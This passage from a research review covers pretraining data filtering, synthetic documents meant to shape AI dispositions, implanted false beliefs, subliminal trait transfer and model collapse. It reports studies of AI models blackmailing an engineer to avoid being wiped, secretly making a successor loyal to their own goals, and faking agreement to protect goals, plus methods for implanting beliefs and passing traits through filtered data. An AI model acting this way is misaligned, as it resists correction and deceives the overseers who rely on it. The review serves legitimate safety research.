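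The team also tried synthetic text as a defence, having Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with false content and mixing the results into mid-training. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### How much depends on the filter

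Anthropic's results are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code and science did not fall significantly.

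Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A large Claude model with written instructions was the best at sorting test documents into harmful and harmless. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The test documents were written by a model, and they probably differ too much from real web pages to predict how well a filter will work on those pages.

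A filter that works on individual tokens can remove much more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier marks individual tokens as medical. The most effective version of the filter replaces those tokens with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the page.

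Rathi and Radford measure the effect by comparing how much computing power filtered and unfiltered models need to predict medical text equally well. After token replacement, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents produced a smaller gap, about 30-fold. Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples a filter misses.

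Their relearning results are less favourable to document filters than those in *Deep Ignorance*. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, restoring medical knowledge after document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring it after a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After token replacement, it took 13 times as many. The two groups used different subjects, attacks and post-training defences, so the figures don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a filtered model's resistance to relearning depends on how little of the subject got through the filter.

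*DETER* (2026) adds a training signal that pushes the model away from predicting medical text. In a 113-million-parameter model, this signal made medical knowledge harder to restore even without a filter, and combining it with document filtering did less damage to general ability. The paper only tests models up to about a billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on dangerous knowledge in a large model.

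### Removing toxic text

The evidence on toxic language points the other way. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Filtering out toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. It lowered their scores on question answering too, while a light quality filter raised them:

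| Filter | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, light | 95% | −2.2 |
| Toxicity, heavy | 76% | −4.2 |
| Quality, light | 91% | +1.2 |
| Quality, heavy | 73% | −0.3 |

The heavy filters of both kinds removed about a quarter of the text, so the amount removed can't explain the gap between them. Fine-tuning reduced but did not eliminate the effects of filtering. These are early models, and even the benefit of quality filters may depend on the computing budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) finds that unfiltered web text works best with enough computation and limited data.

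Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. This Harvard group is not the team behind *Beyond Safe Data*, whose first author is also named Li. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a heavily cleaned web corpus, plus posts from the abusive forum 4chan. They varied 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text constant.

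Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. It represents each one roughly as a direction in its activations, and with more concepts than dimensions some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. In a toy network, a concept with few training examples was highly entangled with other concepts, and adding examples separated it from them. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing a model away from it may also disturb unrelated concepts.

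The researchers tested this with steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text and two common kinds of post-training. An automated rater scored the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, with higher numbers meaning more toxic text:

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
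|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. After each treatment, it was less toxic than the model trained without 4chan data. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and larger shares lost some of the benefit.

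The strong-steering row exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training gives better evidence for the idea, because developers already use it and it brought large improvements on both sets with almost no extra loss of language ability.

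The gain against deliberate attacks is doubtful. With strong steering, program-optimised attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The test used 200 prompts, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Must a model know harm to avoid it?

Li et al. and Maini et al. both propose that a model has to represent harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. Maini et al. base this on the result in the previous section that training only on the safest pages gave a higher attack success rate than training on unaltered text. They think the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen any. Their explanation may be right, but the difference is only five points, and keeping only the safest pages also changes the subjects and styles in the corpus.

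The strong form of the hypothesis is wrong. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. Although the model trained with token replacement knew almost no medicine, it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a sentence made of common words is abusive.

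The model trained with document filtering did badly on the same task, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models filtered by token replacement could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but not to answer questions about vaccines while refusing those about weapons.

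O'Brien and colleagues suggest the hypothesis holds for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, but not for precise knowledge. When they tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning, unlike in their own biology models. The invented drug world in *Beyond Safe Data* fits this division, because harm there depended on specific facts and leaving out the harmful text worked better than rewriting it.

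For toxicity, the hypothesis has reasonable support in small models, but the experiments don't show how many toxic examples a model needs. In the Harvard experiment, a 10% share was about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. The same number of tokens would be about 0.015% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and an imperfect filter could easily leave that much behind. If the number of tokens matters more than their share, large models are already trained on enough abusive text and nobody needs to add any. Li and colleagues did not vary number and share separately.

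### What filters remove by mistake

Most of what a harm filter removes can be harmless even when the filter is accurate, because dangerous documents are so rare. If a share $b$ of documents is dangerous, and the filter catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of removed documents that are dangerous is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose that 0.5% of documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 8% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, 5,000 are dangerous. The filter removes 4,900 of these and misses 100. It also removes 79,600 harmless documents, so 94% of what it removes is harmless.

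The 0.5% is invented, but the other numbers are close to those of the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*. That filter removed 8.42% of all documents, compared with 8.45% in the example, and its term list caught 98% of dangerous documents in tests. Of the test documents that the list flagged, 44% to 58% were dangerous. This is higher than the example's 6% because more than a third of the test documents were dangerous, far more than in any web corpus.

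Adding a second classifier reduces the number of harmless documents removed. One version in *Deep Ignorance*, with a stricter standard for removal, deleted only 0.94% of web documents. In the example, that is 9,400 documents, and nearly half would be harmless even if they included all 5,000 dangerous ones. This version would probably miss more dangerous documents, so the researchers preferred to remove too much.

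Most of the errors involve text on related subjects. The term list includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so a news report on a Covid vaccine could easily contain two of them. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly damages knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Filters for violence and hatred risk removing history. Maini and colleagues rewrote such pages partly so that their model would still learn about events like the Holocaust.

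Toxicity filters also remove the language of particular communities. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the banned-word list used to build C4 disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and lesbian people. A word list cannot distinguish a slur from a group's own use of the word, or pornography from sex education. A trained classifier can learn similar errors if its toxic examples mention a minority more often than its non-toxic ones. The model is then trained on less of what these groups write about themselves, and the general benchmarks developers use to check for damage hardly test for this loss.

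Token filters discard less useful text than document filters. One of Rathi and Radford's sample pages describes a hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella once. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page, while a token filter can hide just a few words. Even so, token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores of Rathi and Radford's models.

A filtered model can also give bad answers instead of refusing. One of Rathi and Radford's models, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. A wrong answer is a good outcome when someone is trying to build a weapon, but a broadly filtered model will give equally wrong answers to patients.

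### Current practice

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories do some basic harm filtering. Few publish enough detail for others to judge it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers' public statements, including OpenAI's on gpt-oss, and found none that gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open model released in November, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These headline safety figures measure how readily Beam complies with requests, but they don't show what dangerous knowledge remains in its weights, which anyone can download and retrain.

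Anthropic has since looked for an alternative to filtering, which it calls "a blunt instrument" because each filtered version of a model needs its own training run. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed by Anthropic and AE Studio, that confines what a model learns from certain texts, such as those on virology, to a separate group of neurons. The developer can delete those neurons from the public version of the model and keep them in a version for a vetted laboratory. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, judged by how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used the method in any released model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either deletion or filtering to separate.

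## Can synthetic text give a model values and dispositions?

Synthetic text can change what a model tends to do as well as what it knows. If a corpus describes AI systems that accept being shut down, for example, a model trained on it may become more likely to accept shutdown itself. The model that generates the text can also pass on its own tendencies through unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. Training on descriptions of AI behaviour has had large effects on models' results in simple tests, but later training often weakens or overrides these effects. Tendencies passed on through unrelated text transfer readily between copies of the same model but only weakly between unrelated models.

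### Stories about well-behaved AI

The web is full of fiction about murderous computers and essays on how AI systems might deceive their developers. When a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model may continue the text in line with these portrayals. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) tested this idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

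One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI, including stories about hostile machines, and replaced it with other pages. The remaining two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents were invented news reports, research papers, film plots and similar texts in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

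The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The second option counts as misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of these. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

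| Change to the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% may therefore include a lot of guessing. The gap between them is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse, but guessing cannot explain the drop to 9%.

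All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on example answers and the same preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the one trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the model. Post-training that covered these behaviours might have narrowed the gap.

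Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training modestly lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49% to 45%. The largest drops were on school science questions and physical common sense.

### Resemblance and timing

Training a model on 2,800 documents about a test scenario more or less gives it the answer. The textbook results remove much of this objection, because misaligned choices fell by 34 points on those questions, almost as much as the 36-point fall on the article questions. But both sets of questions have the same format and author and cover similar risks. A model could do well on both by learning to prefer whichever option mentions honesty or human oversight, without becoming any more likely to act honestly or support oversight.

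The effect also depends little on when the documents appear in training, and nearly all of the gain comes from their content. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had trained on about ten times as many of these tokens from the start.

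Tice and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a developer can add the documents to an existing base model. They still see a reason to add them before post-training, though they have not tested it. A model that starts close to the intended values may be less likely to pick up other goals early in post-training and then pretend to agree in order to protect those goals.

### Larger models and conflicting training

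OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a replication with a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the published documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, without any safety training.

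On the original study's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly led to similar scores, as good as or better than the third model's. When the models acted through tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. If models simply imitated the AIs they read about, the documents about bad behaviour should have done harm. OpenAI suggests that both sets may instead have made alignment more prominent as a subject, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. This resembles the finding that some toxic text makes toxicity easier to train away.

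Documents can also influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour. They found that the same fine-tuning could then lead to different values, depending on the specification.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well this holds up, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about AIs that pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two principles lead to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time,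 and the other chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 of the examples with cases that favoured the cheapest crew cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. The size of the effect is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fitted either principle, so choosing the cheapest crew was the only one of the two that fitted all the fine-tuning data.

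The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. Baines and colleagues left two charter rules out of the fine-tuning data. Charter documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI applying them. Most of these results come from single training runs in one invented setting.

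Anthropic has had more success, and uses the method in its released models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in a fictional scenario where an AI can avoid being wiped by blackmailing an engineer. They cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail. In a similar experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

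Anthropic's later training reinforced the documents, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training had no safety component and Baines and colleagues added contrary examples. That difference could explain much of the disagreement, though the documents also differed. Anthropic also reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three scenarios including blackmail, with post-training data alone. This data consisted of only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma.

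### Implanting beliefs

Developers can use the same technique to make a model believe something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started from a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They generated 40,000 varied documents set in that world, mixed them with 40,000 web pages and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

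The model then used the wrong temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly continued to treat the claim as true when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claim over four turns. When they put a false claim in the prompt instead, the model often abandoned it under pressure. A generator that repeats a mistake across many documents could therefore implant it quite firmly in a model trained on them.

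Implanted claims that contradict basic science were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller model's activations to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events.

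*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, suggests that a more capable model might treat all such documents as a separate class of text. Because nothing else in the corpus mentions the events they describe, the model might recognise that they are invented and keep them apart from its beliefs about the real world. The author speculates that it might then distrust the developers who wrote them.

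A commenter on the post points out that there is no evidence for this, and that Slocum and colleagues found that how reliable a source appeared made little difference. The post's author answers that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the documents made for *Alignment Pretraining*, and that models already represent implausible claims differently. The commenter also suggests telling the model openly why the documents exist. That seems a good answer to the worry about distrust, and it may not make the training much less effective, since Anthropic's stories were plainly fictional and still reduced blackmail.

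### Traits hidden in numbers

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the procedure. A generator model is prompted to love cats and then continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining lists. In many cases, it then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

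Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by looking at a single training step, an argument that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend for image classifiers. In a simplified version, the generator and the student start with identical parameters, and learning to love cats moves the generator's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the number lists changes when each parameter changes. The generator's outputs on those lists then shift by about $J\Delta$. If the student trains to match them by reducing half the squared error, one step of size $\eta$ moves its parameters by

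$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

The product of the two movements shows whether the student has moved the generator's way:

$$\Delta^{\top}s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A small step moves the student towards the generator whenever the cat training has changed the number outputs at all. It cannot move the student away from the generator, because a squared length is never negative. If $\Delta$ came from a gradient step on text about cats, the student's loss on that text falls too.

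Suppose a model has two parameters, and the cat training raises them by 0.3 and 0.1. The number output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first parameter and falls by 2 for each unit increase in the second, so it rises by 0.1 overall. To match this output, the student changes its parameters in proportion to 0.1 and −0.2. Its second parameter falls, whereas the cat training raised it, but the dot product of the two sets of changes is still positive (0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01).

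The argument depends on the two models sharing a starting point. If the student started from a different point, the gap between the models' outputs would include every other difference between them, and the product could be positive or negative. Transfer would still be possible but not guaranteed.

A single step is also weak evidence about a long training run, so Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a small digit classifier through its whole training. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The student trained only to match the generator's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would get 10%. At each step, the gradient for matching the spare outputs pointed only very slightly towards recognising digits, with an average cosine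 similarity of 0.0075 between the gradients for the two tasks. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

One direction in a language model's activations seems to carry most of the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction while the generator was generating its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

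### When another model writes the corpus

Even between copies of one model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

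Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a trait to transfer when training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA is not essential. They also varied what the generator and student had in common. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those successful runs:

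| Generator and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, although having one makes a large difference. Some of the transfer between different models appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

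Part of the signal is how often the generator uses each number, which is simpler than the one-step argument might suggest. Tang and colleagues replaced the generator's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. In students built from the same model as the generator, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer for Pythia models and 5% to 36% for OLMo models. Different models may have learned some of the same associations with particular numbers, which would help explain how a preference passes between them.

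These results suggest that hidden traits are a minor concern when a company pretrains a new model on another model's text. The student starts from random parameters, so the one-step guarantee does not apply. But prose can transmit more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models picked up preferences from models in other families through ordinary text, even though the text had been filtered to remove any mention of those preferences.

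In one of those studies, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the biased model scored existing examples rather than writing new text, and the researchers trained the student on the examples it favoured. A quality filter based on a model's ratings might conceivably have a similar effect, though none of these studies tests that.

The risk is greater when a model writes training data for closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the ethical-advice conversations that Anthropic used to train further versions of Claude Sonnet 4, so the generating model and the trained models had a common starting point. Misaligned behaviour fell sharply, so any unwanted traits that the data passed on did not outweigh the benefit on those tests.

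### The missing full-scale test

*Alignment Pretraining* is the largest of these experiments to vary the text from the first step of training, but it used 550 billion tokens, less than 3% of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It had one training run per condition and no reinforcement learning. The experiments on larger models all added documents after pretraining, so they cannot show whether a full pretraining run on such text would create dispositions that are harder to override.

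Research on subliminal learning is further from that scale. Its language-model experiments fine-tune existing models, usually on the output of one generator with a deliberately exaggerated preference for an animal. A real pretraining corpus dilutes each generator's traces with natural text and other models' output, but it can also contain trillions of tokens from a single generator, while these experiments used thousands of short lists. None of the studies shows which difference would matter more.

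## What is model collapse, and when does it happen?

Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality or variety that happens when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. In the standard mathematical models, training only on the latest model's output eventually destroys almost all variety. Keeping the original data limits the damage, and a steady supply of new natural data can reverse it, provided that the generator samples faithfully from what it has learned, which real generators usually don't do.

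*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made model collapse widely known, distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

### Two small examples

Suppose that a language model is only a table of word frequencies. Someone draws 1,000 words from natural text and counts them, draws 1,000 new words at the frequencies in the table, counts those, and so on. A word with a true probability of 0.001 is missing from the first 1,000 draws with probability

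$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A word with a count of zero gets a probability of zero, so it can't return. A word that survives the first round runs a similar risk in the next. Including first-round losses, the word has vanished after five rounds in about 73% of cases and after ten rounds in about 84%.

The word's average frequency across many runs of the experiment stays at 0.001 throughout, because the word becomes more common than it should be in the few runs where it survives. The process stops only when a single word fills the sample. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so this word eventually disappears in 999 of 1,000 runs.

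The same thing happens with measurements that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), such as people's heights. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the $n$ points from their own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. The fitted variance is therefore too small, on average by a factor of $1-1/n$. If each round draws $n$ points from the last fitted curve and fits a new one, the average variance after $t$ rounds is

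$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 points and 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance remains. With 10,000 points, 99% does.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias and keeps the average variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. The 37% above is also an average across runs, and a typical run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, because training a large language model many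 times to average the results is too expensive.

Increasing the sample size quickly enough can stop the decline. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles each round, the average losses are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis on simplified models of this kind, Ott (2025) proves that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in the training set.

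### Where the errors come from

The word example isolates the error that comes from finite samples, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the main one. They also name an error that comes from using a model class too limited to represent the data, however many samples there are. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps puts a lot of probability in the gap between them. A third error comes from the learning procedure, which may miss the best available model even with unlimited data. These last two errors can add things that the original data never contained, whereas resampling words can only remove words.

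*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a cause that developers control, the way they sample from the generator. In the opening section's example, a temperature of 0.5 turned a 70% chance of "boiling" and a 30% chance of "empty" into 84% and 16%. If another model learns those frequencies perfectly and a developer samples from it at the same temperature, "boiling" rises to 97%, and after a third round to 99.9%. A larger sample doesn't help, because the sampling rule favours the more likely word.

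### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had it write a 64-token continuation for every 64-token passage in the training set. They then trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations.

They measured each model's perplexity on genuine Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after.

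When later generations trained without any original text, the models lost performance. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss ambiguously as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means an increase over 34, the later models had perplexities between 54 and 62, which roughly fits a chart whose scale ends at 60. They still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125M had before fine-tuning. In a milder version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and for ten passes instead of five. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss in this version minor, and the scale of its chart ends at 42.

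The text got much worse over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

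The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the collapse. At each step, they kept the five most probable partial continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes most rare wording, as a very low temperature does. It also encourages repetition, but penalizing repeated phrases made the results worse and roughly doubled the perplexity.

The experiment shows that a small language model can degrade within a few rounds when it trains only on such output. It is weak evidence about pretraining, because the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on a small dataset and discarded all or most of the natural text in each round.

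### Replacement and accumulation

Developers have no reason to delete their natural data after training each model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, with accumulation, in which that output is added to all the earlier data.

They work out the difference for linear regression. Each natural data point has $d$ input numbers and an output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ such points. It then generates $T$ new outputs from its own estimate, with fresh noise, for the next model to train on. Under replacement, the squared error of the $n$th model is

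$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n$$

and under accumulation it is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Under replacement, every round adds a full dose of new noise to the errors already present. Under accumulation, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate by $1/i$ as much. The error is squared, which turns this into $1/i^2$, and the sum of those terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table sets the first model's error at 1:

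| Training data | 10th model | 100th model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Replacement, with a larger synthetic dataset each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the middle row, each model trains on as many data points as under accumulation, but they all come from its immediate predecessor. Having more data therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of accumulation.

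Even under accumulation, later models are up to 64% worse than the first, because no new natural data is added. The proof also assumes that the true relationship is linear and that every generator samples faithfully from its own estimate. Dey and Donoho (2024) argue in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same bound applies well beyond linear regression.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "original" data was synthetic. The table gives the loss on held-out stories:

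| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

The low temperature made replacement far more harmful, as the "boiling" example suggests, but it barely affected accumulation. The loss fell slightly under accumulation, probably because the models trained for more steps on the larger datasets. This drop doesn't show that the added stories taught the models anything new.

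Average loss can also hide damage to the tail of the distribution. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The faces kept major features, such as apparent gender, but glasses and accessories became rarer.

### Lasting harm from synthetic text

*A Tale of Tails* looks at a different kind of harm, which is whether additional data keeps improving a model. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that a corpus consists of items, such as facts or skills, and that the $i$th most common has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The simplest possible learner memorises every item it has seen and fails on the rest. If a generator produces only the $k$ most common items, the error of a learner trained on $T$ synthetic samples scales as

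$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

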